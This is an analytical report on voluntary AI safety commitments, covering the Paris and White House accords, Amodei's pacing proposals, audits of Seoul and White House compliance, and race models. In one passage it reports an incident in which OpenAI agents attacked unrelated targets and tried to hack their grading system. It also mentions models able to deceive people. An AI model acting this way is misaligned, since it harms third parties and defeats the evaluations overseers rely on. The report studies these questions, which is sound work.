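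Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The declaration is open to new signatories. BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, questioned how the commitments would be enforced and how much they could achieve without the two countries leading AI development.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. The article adds that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. The declaration's text largely supports this criticism. It contains no deadline or penalty, and companies need to support independent evaluation only where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practice. A company that already allows a little outside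 testing could argue that it has nothing to change.

In a passage that sounds much stricter, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Companies in the EU already have duties under the AI Act, but in a country with no such standards, the commitment requires nothing. CeSIA's criticism would be weaker if the signatory governments wrote demanding standards, but the declaration does not oblige them to do so by any date.

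### Which developers signed which texts

The lists of signatories overlap less than one might expect from the number of signatures. The table covers eight large developers and uses the Commission's first list for EU signatures.

| | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code 2025 | White House 2026 | Paris 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **OpenAI** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
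| **Google** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Microsoft** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Amazon** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Meta** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **xAI** | No | Yes | In part | Yes | No |
| **Mistral AI** | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Meta accepted three texts that carried no legal consequences and refused the one that did, which fits Kaplan's objection to the EU code. Fear of legal consequences does not explain Google's absence from Paris, because Google had already signed the stricter EU code. A refusal is also hard to interpret when governments choose whom to invite, and a company may stay out for political reasons that have little to do with safety.

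The Seoul commitments are the only one of the five texts that all eight developers signed and that includes a promise to hold back a dangerous model. The eight agreed that there should be a threshold for holding a model back, but each developer set its own.

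## Three views on whether voluntary coordination can work

The Seoul commitments let each company set its own limit on risk. Some people think developers can close gaps like this themselves and should start now. Others think promises are useful mainly until a law replaces them, because a promise cannot bind a company that refuses to make it. A third group opposes a joint slowdown, whether companies or governments organise it. Individuals do not always fit into one group. Amodei, for example, has made the best-known argument for leading by example and has also written one of the most detailed proposals for a law.

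### Companies should start now

In September 2026, Sam Altman said that he would welcome a federal framework, but that OpenAI could start work before Congress passed a law or relaxed the antitrust rules, according to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane makes the same case with a comparison to aviation. Demis Hassabis, who had proposed a standards body in July, wrote that Amodei's September essay "points towards the right path forward" but that its details needed work, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

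Speed is the most practical reason supporters give for voluntary coordination, since a company can change how it tests models without waiting for a vote. AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a June 2026 essay in which Amodei compared the political system to Treebeard, a creature in *The Lord of the Rings* that is wise but needs a whole day to greet another tree.

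Developers also have expertise that governments lack. Their engineers can study a model months before officials or customers see it, so they are well placed to notice new dangers and work out how to test for them. Nicholas Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that developers could reduce catastrophic risks by testing models jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, although fear of antitrust law may deter them.

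Lawmakers can later adopt practices that companies have tried. The clearest example is safety frameworks, which companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish and which the EU included a year later in a code backed by a regulator. Embedded evaluators may be following the same path. Amodei promised them in September 2026, and by the end of November he was citing the White House accord as support for similar steps across the industry. But the accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, without the employee-like access he had promised, which shows that a practice can become much weaker as it spreads.

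Amodei's broader argument for acting first is that a company can show that a responsible practice is possible and make its rivals want to copy it. He calls this a "race to the top", which is different from a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Other developers can adopt safety techniques the company publishes, and its published risk analyses can help the public oversee the whole industry.

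The pressure on rivals comes largely from the hiring effect described earlier, in which companies take more interest in a responsible practice after losing recruits over it. Amodei encourages this by asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks people underestimate these pressures, which, like Adam Smith's invisible hand, work through many separate decisions.

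If he is right, developers could escape even a prisoner's dilemma without an agreement or fines. In the version described earlier, going fast is worth one point more than being careful, whatever the other developer does. If recruits and customers worth more than one point went to whichever developer was more careful, being careful would be the better choice in every case. But recruits must know what each company does and care about it. An engineer can find out whether a company admits outside evaluators far more easily than whether it cut a week from its testing.

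Amodei acknowledges another difficulty. A company can do more to improve its rivals' practices when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his blog thezvi, thinks this drawback outweighs the strategy's benefits, because Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

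Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to act on its mission. Even if that is true, it does not show that rivals would make similar sacrifices. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, makes a related point about independent auditing in Huamani and Chan's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). She says it will remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish the measures they are committing to.

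### Promises are a bridge to law

Amodei's view of legislation has changed with the technology. Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws until June 2026, when he called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and an agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model. The Decoder reports that he cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had disrupted cybersecurity around the world, as evidence that transparency was no longer enough. He compared his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's requirement that an aircraft pass a technical inspection before it carries passengers.

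In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei went further and argued that developers must slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned group of more capable agents could take over the internet.

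He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he now thinks researchers could use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would spend the time running training and monitoring more reliably, making models behave as intended, understanding what happens inside them, and improving tests.

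The September plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, a step Anthropic could take alone. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Amodei thought some forms of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei ranked the possible agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; joint testing before release; a limit on self-improvement; and a general slowdown or pause.

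Part 2, published on 30 November, is mainly about law. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He welcomed the White House accord but argued that the public would be in danger if even one of its six signatories broke its promises, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

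He proposes five principles for a federal law. This paraphrase draws on the long extracts in Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and, for the fifth, on UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026):

1. **Risk assessment:** Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
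2. **Testing and auditing:** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test every frontier model. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier developer gives outside experts roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement:** Developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency can lengthen the wait.
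5. **Pacing:** The law either limits the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, or blocks models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers the second version.

The waiting period is the most novel of these. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March that is much better at AI research than its predecessor. With a 60-day wait, the developer would have to keep using older models to develop the next one until 30 April, while people studied the new model. Safety research would be exempt. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The gap between 14 days and 60 fits Amodei's case for legislation, since a company that waits alone falls behind, but a law would make its American rivals wait too.

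Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Stanton says the politics may become easier when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, although the White House may resist.

Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman published the company's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, within hours of Part 2. It recommends limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman worry mainly that people may be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if it does exactly what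 its makers intended.

They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>N</sub>, its perplexity is the *N*th root of 1/(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>). A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options.

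Comparing companies by perplexity is difficult because their models can split text into tokens differently. For example, one model might treat a long word as a single token and give it a probability of 1/8, for a perplexity of 8. Another might split the word into three tokens and give each a probability of 1/2. The whole word would still have a probability of 1/8, but the perplexity would be only 2. Companies could correct for this by scoring every model per character on the same text, provided no model had trained on it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that developers calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, but its post gives no numerical threshold and doesn't explain how to compare a model's score with human intelligence.

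Amodei and OpenAI differ most on enforcement. Amodei would give an agency the power to stop a company. Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that careful developers do not lose out to careless ones, but they name no enforcer and no penalty for breaking the standards, so their November proposal depends on every frontier developer agreeing to it. OpenAI does not reject regulation, however. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, it wrote that democratic processes should determine the pace of AI, and that no single developer should.

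Other supporters of regulation object to companies having so much influence over the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that international coordination among companies and governments was "highly unrealistic". She suggested that governments could hold companies more responsible for the risks of their technology, or limit the electricity and water available to their data centres.

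Some critics think even Anthropic's standard is far too low, so a law requiring everyone to meet it would not be enough. Mowshowitz calls the standard "woefully inadequate". He supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that a determined company could not easily game. He also reports that developers have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

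Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, has estimated how much time the waiting period would gain. He assumes that a 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in an AI model. In his median result, the wait delays AI that can do all AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

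In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour would not remove the danger, and he thinks Amodei's offer is closer to slowing to 85. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

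Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, thinks the benefits are great, and believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why he is so confident, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

### A joint slowdown is unnecessary or harmful

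Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that companies already have reason to act safely. A developer whose model breaks into a customer's systems may lose the customer and face a lawsuit, so it should want to fix the model whatever its rivals do. Events in late 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic later delayed its next big training run, although no agreement with a rival required them to.

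These decisions also show the limits of the argument. In their November post, Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A company can have a reason to be careful and still be less careful than the public would like, because it does not bear all the harm from an accident.

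A slowdown has drawbacks even if it works. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, many people could die because of a year's delay. He answers that progress would still be fast and that the gain in safety would be worth the wait. Whether it would be depends on how much a year of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can yet measure well. Delaying a model may also delay a defence against other AI, since Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for that.

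The most influential objection in Washington is that China would catch up. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argues that rivals without such safety concerns would use the time to overtake American companies. President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress, according to InfoCom. Amodei partly agrees. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he writes that the American lead limits how much democracies can slow down, and that slowing further would create a significant risk to national security.

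Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). For a rough estimate of how long American developers could slow down before losing this lead, suppose it is nine months and Chinese developers keep advancing at what used to be the American pace. If American developers slow to three-quarters of that pace, they lose a quarter of a month of their lead every month, so the lead lasts three years. It lasts 18 months at half the pace and nine months if they stop completely.

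On these numbers, it seems American developers could slow down mildly and keep their lead, but they could not pause for many years without an agreement with China. Lifland agrees and therefore wants negotiations, whereas Sacks sees the Chinese threat as a reason not to slow down. The calculation may overstate the danger of slowing down if Chinese developers rely on copying American models, because they would then slow down too. Amodei also wants to lengthen the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off China's remote access to data centres.

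Others fear that coordination would harm competition at home. Altman and Brockman give part of this argument in OpenAI's November post, where they write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A common speed limit could weaken all three. Huamani and Chan report that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote in response to Amodei's September essay that a few powerful companies in one country should not write the rules for such an important technology.

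The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made a broader case for start-ups before the debate on pacing began. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) argues that without start-ups, large companies would control the market and customers would get worse products and slower progress. The firm invests in start-ups, so it would profit from rules that favour them. It supports some regulation, and its plan includes a national standard for transparency and protection against catastrophic cyber risks.

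Another objection is to giving officials so much power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but ignores how to make the regulators trustworthy. An agency that can halt a training run could use that power to punish a president's critics or help a favoured company. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, which would make abuse harder but also slow the agency down.

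Sacks opposes waiting for the government but does not rule out voluntary restraint. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without a law, and said that if they did not, he would treat their appeals as an attempt to gain control of regulation. He would therefore see voluntary action as evidence that the companies were sincere. Amodei's supporters could answer that a company may sincerely want a rule for everyone and still be unwilling to accept the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

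### What the disagreement depends on

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much risk is worth accepting for faster medical progress, but much of it depends on facts. Altman and Hassabis have a good case for starting without a law if companies have kept joint promises even when doing so delayed a product or cost them money. The case for legislation is much stronger if companies have kept only the promises that were easy to keep and rewritten the others.

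It also matters whether a company keeps holding back after a rival releases a better model. In Amodei's race to the top, other companies would copy a careful leader, while in the prisoner's dilemma they would take its customers. A short delay by one company is consistent with both, so its rivals' response and whether it then keeps waiting are more useful evidence.

Such evidence is of little use if outsiders cannot confirm it. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, on Tech Trenches, observes that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for the original and revised dates of its training run. The post accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic also disclosed a delay to investors in its prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. Promises become more credible if developers can check one another through tests, incident reports or evaluators with real access,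 but if trade secrets prevent those checks, even an honest company will struggle to prove that it has slowed down.

Whether coordination mostly protects the public or the largest companies depends on the details of each agreement, including who writes the standard and what it costs a small developer to meet it. Amodei's June proposal would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. But Le Pogam thinks rules aimed only at the largest developers would let those companies write the rules and shut others out.

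People on several sides also cite precedents from other industries. Lehane cites aviation, Hassabis the body that regulates American brokers, and Amodei the supervisors who work inside banks. In all three, companies or industry bodies do some of the checking, but a government agency with legal powers backs them. These examples therefore support voluntary coordination only to the extent that companies improved safety before the law required it, or did more than the law required.

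## Whether companies have kept their joint promises

Researchers have had the most time to check the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. They have found that companies kept some promises, changed or dropped others, and followed the wording of some while achieving little of their purpose. For example, a company might offer rewards for finding flaws in its models but exclude the most dangerous flaws.

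### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed check of the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each of the 16 companies that had signed. Seven of the questions concern public reporting, and only two concern rewards for finding flaws. They considered only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two team members scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest, many of which were in dispute because the promises were vague.

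One indicator covers the companies' promise of "a robust insider threat detection program" for their model weights, meaning a way to notice employees who might steal or leak them. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of one in each company's policies, reports and blog posts, partly with an AI search tool. Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had such a programme. Adobe and Amazon got zero because they found no evidence of a programme at Adobe, and none specific to Amazon's main model, Nova.

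Model-weight security has two other indicators. Anthropic got a point for its general security practices but none for restricting access to employees who need it. Its policy described tools for managing access without specifying that they limited access to the weights. Anthropic therefore scored two out of three for this promise, or 67 per cent. The same method produced these overall scores:

| Score | Companies |
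|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average score was about 53 per cent, although versions of the paper give figures from 52 to 54. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Membership itself could earn a company two points for sharing information, but this accounts for only about seven of the 34 percentage points between the members' average and the other companies' average.

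The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17 per cent. The published paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but this does not match the companies' individual scores.

A company could keep a promise, publish nothing about it and score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only the sixth promise, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they did. They argue that it is still fair to judge companies by what they disclose, because the companies made their promises in public and have said they support transparency. They also think companies could reveal more about security without making theft easier, because for each point on model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn it.

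This is a good argument for expecting more disclosure, but a score of zero is still not evidence of a broken promise. The low scores on model weights are especially hard to interpret, because developers have a commercial reason to guard their weights whatever they promised, and a security reason not to publish how they do it. Meta, one of the 11 companies that scored zero, released the weights of its main models, and the promise covered only unreleased weights.

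Some high scores are also less impressive than they look. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, but half the companies got the points automatically because their models did not make such content. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, which was still the best result for any promise. Automatic points also raise overall scores. A company with 11 points out of 30, four of them automatic, would score 37 per cent overall but 27 per cent on the other 26 indicators. Every company reported what its models could do, but it would probably have done so anyway to attract customers.

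The promise to reward outsiders for finding flaws is a clearer example of nominal compliance. A year after the commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, who said that companies were technically meeting most of them, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid people for reporting some flaws but excluded jailbreaks. He thought the promise was worded so vaguely that even such a scheme arguably complied.

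Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI had broken this promise because its scheme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of 2024, gave OpenAI full marks for the same promise. OpenAI may have improved its scheme in the meantime, or Wang and colleagues may have applied a looser standard. Either way, two careful reviewers can reach opposite conclusions when a promise doesn't define success.

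The White House text on testing specifically mentioned a model's ability to copy itself, but Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta told Transformer that it instead tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying. OpenAI reportedly squeezed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week, and a whistleblower said it had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The promise set no minimum testing time, so one week could still satisfy it.

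Public reporting may have worsened since Wang and colleagues collected their evidence. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a university project, measures how much developers disclose about their main models. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). But the researchers changed their criteria and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14, so the fall may exaggerate any change in companies' behaviour. IBM scored 95, far above its result for the White House promises, so a company open about its models may still fall short on its promises.

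### Who published a safety framework

The central Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, is easier to check because it had a deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list apparently compiled around that time, covers all 20 signatories:

- **Published a framework (11):** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose document was a draft
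- **Published something narrower (2):** IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI on its devices
- **Published no framework (7):** 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI

Only one more company seems to have published a framework later that year. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that 12 of the 20 signatories had one by November. The eight without one included all three Chinese companies. The total had apparently not grown by September 2026, when Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, also counted 12 after collecting the public frameworks of all the developers he could find. Eight signatories had therefore missed the deadline by more than a year and a half.

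Some companies that published a framework also fell short. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, compared the frameworks with the text of the Seoul commitments soon after the deadline. It concluded that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had both published documents.

### What the frameworks contain

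*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who makes the decisions.

Under this standard, a company should first define the probability and severity of harm it will accept. It might accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance each year that its models help cause 1,000 deaths. It then needs a measurable warning sign and a measurable standard for its safeguards. For example, if a model enabled untrained people to complete most steps in making a dangerous virus, the company's filters might have to block 99.9 per cent of requests for help. The company would also have to explain why this would keep the risk within its limit, and promise to pause if the filters fell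 short.

Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining acceptable risk. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them, although the Seoul text rules out thresholds that vague. A company with such a threshold has kept its promise to publish a framework, but outsiders cannot use that framework to hold it to account.

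The wording on pauses was often just as loose. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. If one developer releases a more dangerous model, such a rule could permit the others to do the same, and standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own framework.

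Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural because managing the risks of AI is new, while aviation and nuclear power have had decades of practice. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so many of the weaknesses are technically avoidable. For example, seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, which other industries have long used. The scores are based on companies' documents, and a company may be more or less careful than its documents suggest.

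### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute tries to assess more than the documents. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert graded the companies against an absolute standard and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the experts' grades.

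The table shows the overall grades and three of the six areas. Existential safety means preparing for the most extreme risks, such as losing control of AI.

| | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| **OpenAI** | C+ | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C | C | B- | D |
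| **Meta** | D | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| **Z.ai** | D | D- | D- | D | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- | D- | D- | D | F |
| **xAI** | D | F | D | D | F |
| **DeepSeek** | D | F | F | D- | F |
| **Mistral AI** | Not graded | F | F | D- | F |

These grades are partly a matter of judgement. The institute campaigns for at least a temporary ban on superintelligence, and the panel includes Sneha Revanur, whose organisation helped arrange the employees' statement of July 2026. Someone who thinks the extreme risks are small would give less weight to the last column. The experts also graded companies against their own idea of good practice, which is often stricter than anything the companies promised.

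In Seoul, companies agreed to set out what they would do if a model reached a risk threshold. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI has thresholds but no procedure linking them to release decisions, so crossing one need not have any effect. xAI has therefore kept the promise only formally. The report also criticizes two higher-ranked companies. OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Both companies have done more than xAI to keep the promise, but their frameworks still leave the decision to people under commercial pressure to release.

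Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI, had still not published any framework. The report also recommends that Mistral, another signatory, publish a full one.

### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. To measure how often this happens, Zhu compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions. Seven developers had revised their frameworks under a new version label.

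Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, what a commitment covered, who had to act or how firmly it bound the company. If a framework said a company "will" test every new model for hacking skills and the next version said it "may", the commitment would be weaker. Three-quarters of the changes he traced weakened or removed a commitment.

Zhu also checked whether the company disclosed each change in its own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. A company might describe a change clearly, mention the subject without explaining what had changed, or omit it. His lenient measure counts a change as silent only if the company omitted it, while his strict measure also counts vague mentions. If a company made ten material changes, described four clearly, mentioned three vaguely and omitted three, 30 per cent would be silent by the lenient measure and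 60 per cent by the strict one.

The actual figures were similar, at 30 per cent on the lenient measure and 64 per cent on the strict one. On the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakened or removed commitments were changed silently, compared with 52 per cent of strengthened ones. xAI had published no account of any of its four revisions. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, showing every change. But it has withdrawn earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, so outsiders cannot check its list of changes to that document.

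Some changes may be sensible, such as replacing a test that turns out to be useless with a better one. But a company that quietly weakens a commitment doesn't meet the Seoul condition that it publish and explain such changes, even if it had a good reason.

Zhu's method has weaknesses that could affect the exact percentages. One of Anthropic's Claude models first classified the changes, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. Nobody else classified them independently. He also counted a commitment as weakened if one part became weaker and another stronger. However, his corrections to the model's work mostly moved changes from "silent" to "partially announced", which would lower the lenient figure and leave the strict one unchanged.

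The most important changes concern pausing. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain dangers. Some companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Members of the institute's panel called this "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

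The Seoul promise to hold back a model that remains too risky applies whatever rivals do, so a pause that depends on competitors is hard to reconcile with it. But a company could still claim to have kept the promise if it took its rivals into account when setting its threshold. For example, it could decide that a risk is tolerable if other models already create it.

### Did the promises change what companies did?

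A company may also keep a promise because it was already doing what it promised. The Seoul commitments drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes. For those three, the promise to have a framework mostly described what they were already doing. The same may be true of the White House commitments. In Wang and colleagues' study, the seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the promises were closer to what the first group already did.

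The other Seoul signatories provide better evidence that a promise can change behaviour. Seventeen of the 20 started without a framework, and nine of those later published one. xAI had only a draft around the deadline, which suggests that the deadline put some pressure on it. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign, still had no published framework in mid-2026.

The Seoul promise should not get credit for all nine frameworks, though, because a company already planning to write one would have been more willing to sign. A company might also have written one to join the Frontier Model Forum, which requires published safety guidelines, or to prepare for the EU's rules. Eight of the 17 signatories published no framework, so signing was clearly not enough by itself.

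Legislation now makes it even harder to tell what effect the promises have. California requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company may now follow its framework because of the law rather than because of what it promised in Seoul. The law may also give companies a reason to make their commitments weaker or vaguer, since a commitment to "consider" a pause is much harder to violate than a commitment to pause.

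California requires companies to justify material changes within 30 days, but Zhu points out that the justification need not list every commitment that changed. He would require such a list. Without one, a company could give a reasonable explanation for a revision as a whole but not mention that it had removed a test.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they have done about each part of it and whether they would have done the same anyway. Such reports would depend on the companies' honesty, but an auditor could check many of the claims against dated records. For instance, if a company said it had created a testing team because of a promise, its hiring records would show whether the team existed before the promise.

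## Whether a developer slows down when its rivals may not

Some developers now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. In 2013 researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford explained why they might, publishing the best-known model of a race in which every team cuts back on safety for fear of losing.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *m*, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level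 of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the team dislikes losing. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

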